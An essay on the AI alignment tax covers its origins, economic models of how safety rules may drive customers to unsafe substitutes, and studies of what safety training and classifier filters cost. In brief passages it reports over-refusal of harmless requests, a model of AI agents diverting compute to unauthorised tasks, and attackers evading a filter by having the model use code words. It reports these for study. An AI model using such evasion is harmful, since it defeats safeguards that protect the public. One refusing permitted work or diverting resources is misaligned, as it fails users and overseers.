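# How the size of the alignment tax affects the number of unsafe AI systems

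## What the alignment tax is and who pays it

An alignment tax is the extra money and time, and sometimes the lost performance, involved in building a safe AI system instead of an otherwise equal unsafe one. Alignment means getting a system to act as its developers or users intend. To do this, a developer may pay people to grade the system's answers, delay a release for testing, or ship a model that refuses requests it could have handled. The developer bears the tax first and may pass it on to customers through higher prices or a slower or weaker service.

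A law can impose the alignment tax on some developers by requiring them to run safety tests and add safeguards. This makes their products more expensive or worse, so some customers may switch to products the law doesn't cover, such as a foreign company's model or one that anybody can download. A larger tax gives them a stronger reason to switch. If enough customers switch, and the products they switch to are less safe, the number of unsafe systems in use will fall by less than legislators intended, and could even rise.

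### Where the idea comes from

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the name. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), a page on the explainer site Arbital, the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that aligning an advanced AI takes extra code and testing and rules out the fastest way of doing some things. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) Yudkowsky compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every corner, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of success. Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project will normally need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. He supported this with analogies, including NASA software that cost 100 times the usual amount per line because it had to be almost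 free of bugs. He offered the figure as a sensible working premise about a future superintelligence, not as a measurement of today's chatbots.

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who works on alignment, supplied the name in the talk *Current work in AI alignment* and credited Yudkowsky with the idea. The talk, given in August 2019, is the earliest use in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry, though the EA Forum dates the published version to April 2020. Christiano described a user who wants an AI that is competent and also robustly tries to help. If those two wishes conflict, the tax is "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Christiano measured this cost in lost competence, whereas Yudkowsky had measured it in time. Later usage includes both, and LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry warns that the word "tax" can mislead because it covers developers' time, extra computing and lost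 performance as well as money.

LessWrong's entry also describes two extremes. With no tax, a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one, so developers have no reason to deploy the unsafe one. With an unlimited tax, a system loses all of its performance when it is aligned, so developers must choose between an unsafe system and none. Real cases should fall somewhere in between.

The alignment tax may also be negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues for techniques that would make a model both safer and more capable, so that developers would adopt them out of self-interest. The 2022 blog post *pop culture alignment research and taxes* offers some early evidence. It describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which training on human ratings made small models worse at a range of tests and larger ones somewhat better. The post also raises the objection that this training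 may add very little safety, in which case its low tax tells us nothing about the tax on making models truly safe. That objection is hard to dismiss, because an alignment tax is always relative to a particular standard of safety, and it can be low for one standard and very high for another.

Christiano saw two ways to respond to the alignment tax. One is to pay it, which requires companies or governments willing to do so, or agreements that let a group of competitors pay it together. The other is to reduce it through research, either by advancing kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making the existing kinds easier to align. A legal obligation is a form of the first response. It compels developers to pay the tax when they won't do so voluntarily, and it works better the more research has already reduced the tax.

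### Money, performance and delay

A safe system can lose to an unsafe one because it performs worse, costs more or arrives later. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or run, and date-competitive if it arrives no later than they do, or not much later. The alignment tax takes three corresponding forms. A safeguard that refuses legitimate questions lowers performance, a second model that checks every answer costs money, and months of testing delay the release.

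Which form of the tax matters most depends on how developers compete. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first AI past some threshold improves so fast that its owners gain a decisive lead. Only the date matters there, so a project that needs 100 more days loses even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. In another, AI spreads through the world economy over decades, and the designs with the best mix of cost and performance win, while the date hardly matters. The ordinary market for AI services looks more like the slow scenario, because customers choose among systems already on sale by quality and price. Delay still matters somewhat, since customers can buy a rival's model while a developer finishes testing.

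*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the alignment tax, from the developer's side, into lost performance, the effort and expense of development, and the time it takes to turn a pretrained model (the raw product of the first stage of training) into one aligned enough to deploy. Development expense is worth treating separately because a developer pays it once, however many customers there are. Spread over billions of requests, it may barely affect the price, whereas a checker that runs on every request adds to the cost of each one. Two safety measures with the same total cost could therefore drive away quite different numbers of customers.

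### Why customers might end up with less safety

Where safety is voluntary, a developer buys a safeguard only if it is worth the price to the developer. A company that expects a safeguard to save it $1 million in lawsuits and lost business will buy it at $600,000 but not at $3 million, even if a failure would cost other people $50 million. If the company declines the safeguard, those people bear the risk of that loss.

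*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives three reasons to think developers will often decline to pay the tax. Competition can make it rational to put resources into getting ahead of rivals. Gains in usefulness are easier to see and measure than reductions in large-scale risk. Developers may also capture much of the value of their systems without bearing an equal share of the damage from a catastrophe, though the paper does not try to assess how uneven that split is.

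A safety requirement is a measure that a law or government order obliges a developer to take. The developer can't legally decline, but customers can still switch from a covered system, one that the requirement reaches in practice, to a substitute that it doesn't reach. Developers can sometimes move too, by building or selling somewhere else. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the customers' side of the problem in 2022, in a sentence that Wiktionary quotes. They wanted an alignment method without a tax, because a tax encourages "the use of models that are unaligned but more capable". They weren't writing about legal requirements, but their reasoning still applies, since a customer who gets a worse answer has little reason to care whether a statute or a company policy made it worse.

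The claim depends on four conditions. The tax must reach customers, through the price or the quality of the service. Customers must mind it enough to leave. They must leave for a substitute, rather than choose another covered system or stop using AI for that task. And the substitute must be unsafe by the same test that the requirement sets. If any condition fails, the effect shrinks or disappears. Kokotajlo worried that unaligned systems would win by cutting ethical corners, but he allowed that the gains from doing so are plausibly small, in which case only extremely intense competition on cost and performance would be a danger.

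### How customers reach a model

A language model reads and writes tokens, fragments of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Companies usually charge for each token in the customer's input (prompt tokens) and the model's output (completion tokens), and they count any reasoning the model does before it answers as output. So a safeguard that makes a model reason for longer raises the customer's bill even if the price per token stays the same.

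Businesses commonly use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model on another company's computers and receive answers. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, does not publish its trained parameters, or weights, and can filter requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them, including by training the safeguards out. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer cannot recall them.

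Large models need expensive hardware, so many users of open-weight models pay a hosting company to run them. The economist Andrey Fradkin named DeepInfra, Fireworks, Cerebras and Groq as examples in the seminar *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The host may be in a different country from the developer, which matters a good deal for drafting rules.

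Two hosts of the same model don't sell quite the same thing either, so a substitute is, strictly speaking, a model at a particular host. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compares hosts that run identical models on identical tasks. Price had almost no relation to accuracy (the rank correlation was 0.05), though more expensive hosts tended to be faster. Some hosts did much worse than the rest on harder reasoning tasks. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) therefore treats the combination of host, model, task and time as the unit of measurement. Safety could also vary between hosts, because one company can put a filter in front of the same weights that another serves without one.

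Routing marketplaces, which pass customers' requests to many model hosts, make it very easy to switch from a covered system to a substitute. The best known in the research is OpenRouter, which Alex Atallah and Louis Vichy founded in 2023. According to the programming site Real Python, a customer can spend one prepaid balance on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and others, and OpenRouter sends the request to another host if one goes down. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025) reports that OpenRouter offers more than 300 models from over 60 providers and that over half of its use comes from outside the United States.

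Economists like OpenRouter because its records show what customers chose and what they paid. But *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that the records cover just under 1% of all inference (the running of trained models). Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, call the platform representative, but that seems generous. Its customers picked a service built for switching between models, and they probably switch more readily than a bank with a two-year contract and a compliance department.

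### Trained, deployed, used

"More unsafe systems get built" can mean that developers train more unsafe models, that companies sell more unsafe products, or that people use unsafe systems more. A safety requirement can reduce one of these while increasing another. For example, it might stop a developer from training a risky new model but lead customers to use a risky older one that is free to download, so unsafe use rises without anyone training a new model.

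The counts also differ greatly in size. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) used records of 3,237 models from the research organisation Epoch AI and a list of 318 models available through OpenRouter. The two lists serve different purposes, so the ten-to-one ratio only roughly illustrates how much a count of models can differ from a count of products. Usage is even more uneven. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek handled 14.37 trillion tokens on OpenRouter between November 2024 and November 2025. Those from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer in the top ten, handled 0.92 trillion, although a list of models would give the two companies similar weight.

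Better alignment can make a system safe enough that its developer wants to release it, but still too risky for society at large. Guest and colleagues call this situation the dangerous valley. Partial safeguards could therefore increase the number of unsafe products on sale, even if no customer goes abroad.

The number of unsafe systems in use matters most for judging a law, because an unused model harms nobody. For this purpose, an unsafe system is one that is in use and fails the requirement's safety test, whether or not the requirement covers it.

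Economists measure how use responds to price with the price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 1.1 (ignoring the minus sign), a 10% price rise cuts purchases by about 11%. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), the paper version of Fradkin's seminar, reports preliminary short-run estimates just above one. An elasticity measures how much purchases fall, but not where the buyers go. It also covers only the part of the tax that is included in the price. The effects of refused requests and late releases must be estimated separately or converted into money first.

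Falling AI prices don't by themselves remove the alignment tax, because the tax is a gap between two systems on sale at the same time, and the substitutes get cheaper too. Du estimates that prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. A tax of a few percent may still have little effect, because customers already accept a much larger price gap. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence, according to Demirer and colleagues. Customers who still pay ten times as much for a closed model presumably have a reason other than price, so a few percent more may not change their minds.

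## Defining the number to be estimated

The number to estimate is how many more or fewer unsafe systems people use because of the alignment tax. The calculation depends on whether developers can choose to avoid the tax.

### When developers can decline

Suppose that N developers each offer one system, and that each has a limit, the most it would pay to make that system safe. Limits differ because circumstances do. A company that sells to hospitals has more to fear from a lawsuit than one that sells to hobbyists. Let t be the alignment tax, as a percentage of what the system would otherwise cost, and let F(t) be the share of developers whose limit is below t. Those developers decline to pay, so the number of unsafe systems is

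N · F(t)

A developer's limit is the largest alignment tax it would accept. If 10 of 100 developers have limits below 5%, 15 have limits below 10%, and 60 have limits below 15%, then raising the tax from 5% to 10% adds five unsafe systems, while raising it from 10% to 15% adds 45. In general, a small rise Δt from a tax of t adds about N · f(t) · Δt unsafe systems, where N is the number of developers and f(t) is the density of their limits at t. A research breakthrough that cuts the tax by five points could therefore prevent 45 unsafe systems or only five, depending on where the tax stood before. Limits are hard to observe because a developer's behaviour shows only whether its limit is above or below the current tax.

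Paul Christiano proposes two responses to the tax. Persuading developers to accept it raises their limits, which lowers F(t) at every level of tax, while research lowers t itself. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also assumes that adoption depends on the tax. It recommends adding synthetic text to a model's training data to improve its later behaviour, partly because developers more readily adopt safety techniques that are simple to add and reduce capability only slightly. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) treats the tax as a function of a system's capability, so a value of t measured on this year's models may be wrong for next year's.

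A developer's limit also depends on its rivals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that can win a race to build the first powerful AI by cutting precautions. The chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, skill and corner-cutting matter equally, and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. In *To regulate or not* (2019), being careful costs teams money and also slows them down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the fear of coming second keeps everyone racing however large the catastrophe, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that two firms facing an intermediate risk could settle into either racing or restraint. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled one of three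 labs slowing alone to the pace that would be best for all three jointly. In an illustrative calibration, this achieves 27% of the risk reduction that would result if all three were held to that pace.

### When a law makes them pay

Under a safety requirement, covered developers can no longer decline, so the calculation uses customers' choices instead of F(t). It helps to count a system as one customer's use of one model for one job. Two companies that use the same model then count as two systems, and either can stop using it while the other continues.

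| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R | covered systems in use before the requirement |
| u₀ | share of those that would be unsafe without it |
| λ | share of covered systems that customers abandon because of the tax |
| d | diversion share: the fraction of abandoned systems that customers replace with a substitute |
| u₁ | share of those substitutes that are unsafe |
| t | alignment tax, as a fraction of the price |
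| ε | group elasticity: how strongly purchases fall when all covered systems become dearer together |

Without the requirement, R·u₀ covered systems are unsafe. With it, every covered system that stays in use passes the safety test, so that number falls to zero. Meanwhile customers abandon R·λ systems and replace R·λ·d of them with substitutes, of which R·λ·d·u₁ are unsafe. Subtracting what the requirement removes from what it adds gives

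net change = R · (λ·d·u₁ − u₀)

The requirement therefore reduces the number of unsafe systems only if λ·d·u₁ is smaller than u₀. The size of the market, R, scales the effect but can't change its direction. If every unsafe system does equal harm, dividing λ·d·u₁ by u₀ gives the leakage rate, which is the rise in harm outside the rule's reach per unit of harm removed inside it. A leakage rate above one means that the requirement increases the number of unsafe systems.

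The product of three fractions is usually small. If half of customers left, half of those chose substitutes, and half of the substitutes were unsafe, the new unsafe systems would amount to one eighth of the original market. The requirement would still reduce the total if more than one in eight covered systems had been unsafe to begin with. The initial unsafe share, u₀, therefore matters at least as much as what customers do. A requirement that covers a mostly safe market can eliminate few unsafe systems, but it can drive away just as many customers.

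### The break-even tax

The share who leave depends on the tax. The simplest assumption is that the elasticity ε stays constant, whatever the price. If developers pass the whole tax on, the price rises by a factor of 1 + t and purchases shrink by a factor of (1 + t)^(−ε). The share lost is therefore

λ = 1 − (1 + t)^(−ε)

For a small tax this is roughly ε·t. With an elasticity of one, a 10% tax drives away about 9% of use.

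The break-even tax is the value of t at which λ·d·u₁ equals u₀, so that the requirement creates as many unsafe systems as it removes. Substituting for λ and solving for t gives

break-even tax = (1 − u₀ / (d·u₁))^(−1/ε) − 1

If u₀ is one fifth of d·u₁, the break-even tax is 25% when the elasticity is one and about 12% when it is two. If u₀ is at least d·u₁, there is no break-even tax, because the requirement would reduce the number of unsafe systems even if every customer left.

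The formula needs the group elasticity because a requirement makes all covered systems more expensive at once. A single developer's elasticity would usually be too high, since many of its lost customers move to another covered developer. Lost performance and delay count towards t as the price rise that customers would dislike as much. This conversion is rough, since a customer whose requests the safeguards refuse may leave at once, whereas one facing a higher bill might cut back gradually. Assuming a constant elasticity is also rough when the tax is large.

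Compliance may also be incomplete. If a share u_c of the remaining covered systems still fails the test, the net change becomes R · (λ·d·u₁ + (1 − λ)·u_c − u₀), and the break-even tax falls.

A less obvious assumption is that covered systems which were already safe bear the same tax as the rest. The possibility of backfiring depends on it. When a customer replaces an unsafe covered system with an unsafe substitute, the total stays the same. It rises only when someone leaves a safe covered system for an unsafe substitute. If the requirement cost nothing to developers who already met its standard, only the R·u₀ unsafe systems would become dearer, and the net change would be

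−R·u₀ · (1 − λ·d·u₁)

A requirement that costs careful developers nothing can never increase the number of unsafe systems. Real requirements do cost them something, such as documentation, audits or a wait for approval. An estimate should therefore separate the cost of becoming safe from the cost of proving it, because only the cost of proving it can make a requirement increase that number.

### Weighting by severity

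A plain count treats an unsafe homework helper and an unsafe hacking assistant as equals. To weight by severity, replace each share of unsafe systems with an average expected harm. Let h₀ be the yearly harm from an average covered system without the requirement, h_c the harm from one that stays in use under it, and h₁ the harm from an average substitute. Then

net change in harm = R · (λ·d·h₁ + (1 − λ)·h_c − h₀)

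The number of unsafe systems and the harm they cause can move in opposite directions. A requirement could reduce the number but increase the harm if the few customers who leave are the ones with the most dangerous uses. It could do the reverse if the substitutes are numerous but too weak to do much damage.

How much weight an extra unsafe system deserves also depends on which systems can cause a disaster. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) considers two cases. If every developer's system can cause a disaster independently, the risks accumulate, so ten systems with a 1% chance each give a total risk of about 9.6%. If only the winner of the race to develop the technology can cause one, the total stays at 1%, however many equally risky competitors there are. The first case fits harms such as fraud and cyberattacks, which many systems can assist. The second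 fits loss of control over the most advanced system, where even many less capable open-weight substitutes would add little risk.

Severity also affects how to average the tax. The EA Forum post *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving expensive, very safe systems for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk, which would keep the average overhead small. The formula for λ partly supports this. With an elasticity of one, doubling the price of 1% of use drives away half of that use, or 0.5% of the total. Spreading the same charge over all use, as a 1% tax, drives away almost twice as much. But all the use lost under the concentrated tax is for dangerous tasks. Weighted by severity, the concentrated tax could easily be worse, unless those customers have no other system to switch to.

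### Revenue and later systems

The formula describes a single change in customers' choices. Over several years, their spending also matters, because a customer who moves to a substitute may help pay for its successor. A requirement could therefore lead customers to finance new developers that it doesn't cover.

To include this effect, let p₁ be a customer's yearly spending on a substitute, and let k be the number of additional unsafe systems in use that result from each extra dollar of revenue. Each year then adds k·R·λ·d·p₁ unsafe systems. If that rate is constant and the systems stay in use, a requirement that initially cuts the number will lose its whole gain after

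(u₀ − λ·d·u₁) / (k·λ·d·p₁) years

The value of k could be close to zero for some substitutes. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines pays the model's developer nothing, and a company that rents the model from a host may be paying only the host. The value should be larger for a foreign developer that sells access to a closed model.

Indirect effects don't necessarily add to the leakage, though. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) modelled an economy in which AI agents divert some of their computing capacity from useful work to unauthorised tasks, which raises the risk of a loss to everyone. In a numerical example with two industries, a small charge on AI capacity in one industry improves human welfare, while a charge on the other reduces it. Each charge also changes investment and prices in the untaxed industry, which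 affects the agents' incentive to do useful work there. Pinter's charge isn't a safety requirement, and the example shows only what is possible.

### Do covered systems become safer?

So far the requirement has worked on the systems it covers. Economists and computer scientists have modelled whether it would work, and they disagree.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, considered a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. The developer chooses how much safety to build in, then the specialist adds more. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. Each pays for the safety it contributes, and that cost grows with the square of the amount.

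In the worked example, the companies split the revenue equally and each contributes 0.25 to safety, so the final product reaches a safety level of 0.50 without any regulation. A law then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, which it already exceeds. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 even without its help, so it contributes nothing and leaves the specialist to supply the full amount. Safety falls to 0.49. The developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, while the specialist's drops from 0.19 to almost nothing.

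A fall of 0.01 is trivial, but other floors lower safety by more. With the same equal split, the model's equations imply that any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to the level of the floor, so safety falls by about a quarter at worst. A floor below 0.375 has no effect, and one moderately above 0.50 raises safety. Laufer and colleagues proved that every game of this form has some weak floor that lowers safety, as long as both companies receive part of the revenue.

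Nobody in this example switches to a substitute. A count of unsafe systems would not show the problem, because products at 0.50 and at exactly 0.49 both pass a test with a threshold of 0.49. Detecting the decline requires a measure of how safe the systems are, such as the severity-weighted version of the formula.

Regulating both companies works much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third, to 0.25. Both would have liked to invest more from the start, but without a law to bind them, neither could trust the other to follow through. In such a case the alignment tax is negative for the companies that pay it, at least over some range, and they have no cost to pass on to customers.

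In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) found no backfiring. In Tsoy's model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, and the firms bear the cost of its accidents. Tsoy's example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency loses business as a result, so it will train the language model further itself or pay the provider for a safer one. More safety data reduces the accident rate, with diminishing returns.

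Each firm has a target level of safety that depends on what accidents and training cost it. If the provider supplies less than the target, the firm makes up the difference. A legal minimum raises safety if it is above the target and otherwise has no effect. A minimum imposed on the provider also can't reduce total safety. But strict rules can cut profits so much that firms decline to use the model or the provider leaves the market.

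Tsoy attributes the disagreement with Laufer and colleagues to the latter's stylised cost function and omission of bargaining and competition among the firms. Judging from the equations, the disagreement seems to arise more specifically from whether downstream firms compensate when the developer supplies less safety. In the Laufer model, an unregulated specialist adds the same amount of safety however little the developer supplied, so the developer's neglect makes the final product less safe and reduces the developer's revenue. A legal floor forces the specialist to compensate, and the developer can exploit that. In Tsoy's model, the firms already compensate without a law, so a weak floor gives the provider nothing new to exploit.

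Which account fits better probably depends on who gets hurt. A travel agency has good reason to correct a chatbot that misleads its own customers. It has much less reason to correct a weakness that lets a stranger use the chatbot to plan a cyberattack. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks from the analysis. The firms' voluntary target could be very low for harms to outsiders. A weak floor might then change little, while a strong one would impose a tax that neither the firms nor their customers wanted.

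Jensen and colleagues approached the question from the cost side. Their developers buy computing power and divide it between performance, which improves the chance of winning a race, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. Safety becomes harder to achieve as performance rises. If α and β describe how fast safety and performance grow with the computing power devoted to each, and θ describes how strongly performance undermines safety, then for identical developers a higher price of computing makes a disaster less likely only if

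θ > α/β

More expensive computing shrinks both budgets, so its effect on safety depends on which cut matters more. Let α and β both be 0.5. If θ is 2 and both budgets halve, a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 41%, because the weaker system is much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the same cuts make the odds fall by about 16%. A requirement that reduces developers' computing budgets could therefore make covered systems safer or less safe, apart from the effect of the safeguards it prescribes.

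Jensen and colleagues also examined what happens when developers pay different prices. A very large subsidy to one developer makes a disaster almost impossible, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy often makes a disaster more likely by intensifying the race. A safety requirement that covers only some developers resembles a subsidy, normally a small one, to those it doesn't cover. The comparison is loose because the model concerns the price of computing, not the cost of safeguards. They checked their claims by solving the model for many sets of values, so the results are patterns in simulations rather than mathematical proofs.

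### Where open-weight rivals fit

We can learn much less from these models about customers who leave. Jensen and colleagues include neither customers nor any way for developers to enter or quit the race. Laufer and colleagues include only one general-purpose developer, so a specialist who dislikes its model can't switch to another and can only give up. In the notation above, both models set the diversion share to zero. Their results help estimate how safe the remaining covered systems will be, but they can't show whether a requirement backfires through substitution.

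Two models treat openness as a developer's choice. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) finds that a penalty for keeping an AI model closed can make both the developer and the company adapting it worse off without making it any more open. If the penalty and the required degree of openness are both too high, the developer releases nothing. Rules can therefore change the supply of open-weight models as well as the demand for them. Gan finds that open source would slow a race if every lab published its discoveries immediately, because no lab could get ahead. This result applies more to research findings than to downloadable models, and Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who would also read the findings.

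Tsoy considers open-weight models in an appendix. If firms can threaten to switch to one, the provider has to lower its fees, but investment in safety stays the same as long as they don't carry out the threat. Firms that switch lose whatever safety training the provider would have added and replace it only up to their own target, so total safety is generally lower than it would have been with the provider's model. A firm that moves from a covered model to an open-weight one may therefore end up with a less safe system, even if the two models start out equally safe.

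## Measuring the performance that safeguards cost

The formula for the break-even tax requires a value for t, the alignment tax as a fraction of the price. Lost performance is the hardest part of t to measure because it doesn't appear on any bill. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it reason worse. When customers use the model, a filter that looks for dangerous requests can block harmless ones, and running the filter takes computing power.

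### Reasoning lost in training

Anthropic's experiments in 2021 and 2022 found a small or even negative alignment tax in larger models, but those models answered straight away. Results have been less encouraging for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with s1.1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model that had no safety training after it learned to reason. They trained it for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, and tried two sets of these examples. In DirectRefusal, each response is a short, fixed thought and a flat refusal, while in SafeChain it includes a long chain of thought about the question. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on two mathematics tests and GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and had an automated judge count its harmful answers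 to 1,000 new harmful questions.

| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by more than the reasoning training had raised it. SafeChain preserved most of the model's reasoning ability but left nearly a third of its answers harmful. If a law allowed harmful answers to 40% of these questions, a developer could comply by using SafeChain, and the model would lose 11% of its accuracy. A limit of 1% would require something like DirectRefusal, which reduced accuracy by 49%.

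Safety training can also reduce a model's performance without making it safer. When Huang and colleagues applied SafeChain to another reasoning model, LIMO, its accuracy on GPQA fell by eight points while its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Training took only ten minutes on eight high-end processors with DirectRefusal and fifteen with SafeChain, so nearly all of the alignment tax was lost performance.

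The harmful answers varied in seriousness. One example from Huang and colleagues is a question about the Spanish equivalent of "the f word". Refusing to answer it prevents very little harm, so a low score on this test doesn't necessarily mean that a model is safe in the ways legislators care about.

### Training methods that reduce the loss

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the examples used in safety training were lowering performance. These examples usually come from another model or from human writers. Training on them teaches a model to refuse, but also shifts its way of reasoning towards that of whoever wrote them.

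The DGR method has the model rewrite each example in its own words before training on it. A filter rejects rewrites that exceed 5,000 tokens or comment on the task instead of doing it, and the original example takes their place. The rest of the training is unchanged.

On a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on four reasoning tests was 57.8% before any safety training. Ordinary training on DirectRefusal reduced it to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten version reduced it to 48.7%. The model responded safely to 96.3% of the harmful prompts after training on the rewritten version, compared with 99.5% after ordinary training. Rewriting therefore prevented about three quarters of the accuracy loss and made the model slightly less safe. It helped much less with STAR-1, a set of examples that had reduced accuracy less to begin with. Rewriting those examples raised accuracy only from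 40.7% to 44.1%. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make a model refuse effectively, which suggests that developers may be training on far more safety data than they need.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, went further and tried to eliminate the loss. They define the safety tax as

max(0, J_before − J_after)

where J is the model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks, before and after safety training. By this definition the tax can't be negative, since any improvement counts as zero.

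Their method works on the individual steps of training. At each step, the training software calculates one adjustment to the model's parameters that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. Call these directions s and r. If their inner product s·r is negative, the safety adjustment would make reasoning worse, so the software replaces it with

s − (s·r / |r|²) · r

This correction subtracts the part of s that opposes r and keeps the rest. For a very small step, the corrected adjustment no longer harms reasoning. Real steps are larger, so a small loss can still accumulate, and Sun and colleagues derive an upper limit for it.

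In their tests, the loss nearly disappeared. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 65.5% on mathematics, coding and general knowledge before the training and 64.8% after it, while its average safety score rose from 44% to 93%. A 14-billion-parameter model's average performance rose from 73.4% to 73.8%. They also trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

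But their definition leaves out refusals of harmless requests. On three sets of harmless prompts designed to catch overcautious models, refusals rose from 4.7% to 22.3%. The figure was 47.7% without extra training to discourage needless refusals. Ordinary customers rarely send such prompts, so they would see far fewer refusals. Still, part of the tax seems to have moved from reasoning to refusals, which reasoning tests don't measure.

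None of these percentages is a good estimate of t for a commercial model. The researchers mostly used small open-weight models and added safety training at the end, whereas a large developer can combine it with the rest of the training and has much more data. Exam questions are also a poor stand-in for the work that customers pay for. The studies are better evidence that the same improvement in safety can reduce performance a lot or hardly at all, depending on the method. A requirement that prescribed a particular training method could keep a tax in place that research would otherwise have removed within a year or two.

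### What a filter costs to run

Many developers also put a filter around the finished model. Anthropic's filters, called constitutional classifiers, are smaller AI models trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They block a conversation when they detect something forbidden.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original version of the filter added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. If prices rose in proportion to computing costs, the filter alone would be a 24% alignment tax. The actual price increase would probably be smaller, since prices also cover research, staff and profit.

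A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that used much less computing power. The old system used separate classifiers for the customer's prompt and the model's answer. Attackers got around it by telling the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, so that the answer looked innocent by itself. Anthropic's researchers fixed this by having one classifier read the answer together with the prompt, but that made the filter use 50% more computing power.

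They then reduced the extra computation by checking most conversations with only a linear probe. As the model writes, it produces internal numbers called activations. The probe estimates whether the conversation is harmful from a weighted sum of these numbers. Because the model produces them anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. The system sends suspicious conversations to a full classifier and combines the two scores to decide whether to block.

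Anthropic ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the full classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. It needed 3.5% as much computing as a filter of the old design. If the old design adds about 24% to the cost of running a model, the new one adds less than 1%. This comparison is rough because the two papers tested different combinations of models.

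The new filter, which costs less to run, was also harder to defeat. Testers paid to attack it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. One weakness is too few to give a precise rate, but there is no sign that Anthropic weakened the protection to cut the cost. The new design contributed less to the fall in refusals, since the old system refused only 0.073% of requests when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it with their own models.

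### Harmless requests that Fable 5 redirects

Those classifiers screened for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and few customers make such requests. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, has a much broader filter that covers cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its output). When the filter flags a request, a less capable model automatically answers instead, which is called a fallback. At launch, the substitute was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

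Many of the flagged requests were harmless, as Anthropic expected. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that if a classifier blocks only requests that look clearly dangerous, it will miss some dangerous ones that look ordinary. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to also block some requests that are probably benign, which it calls the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and in biology it blocked almost everything. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while researchers built a more precise filter. Both options impose an alignment tax on customers, and Anthropic chose lost performance over delay.

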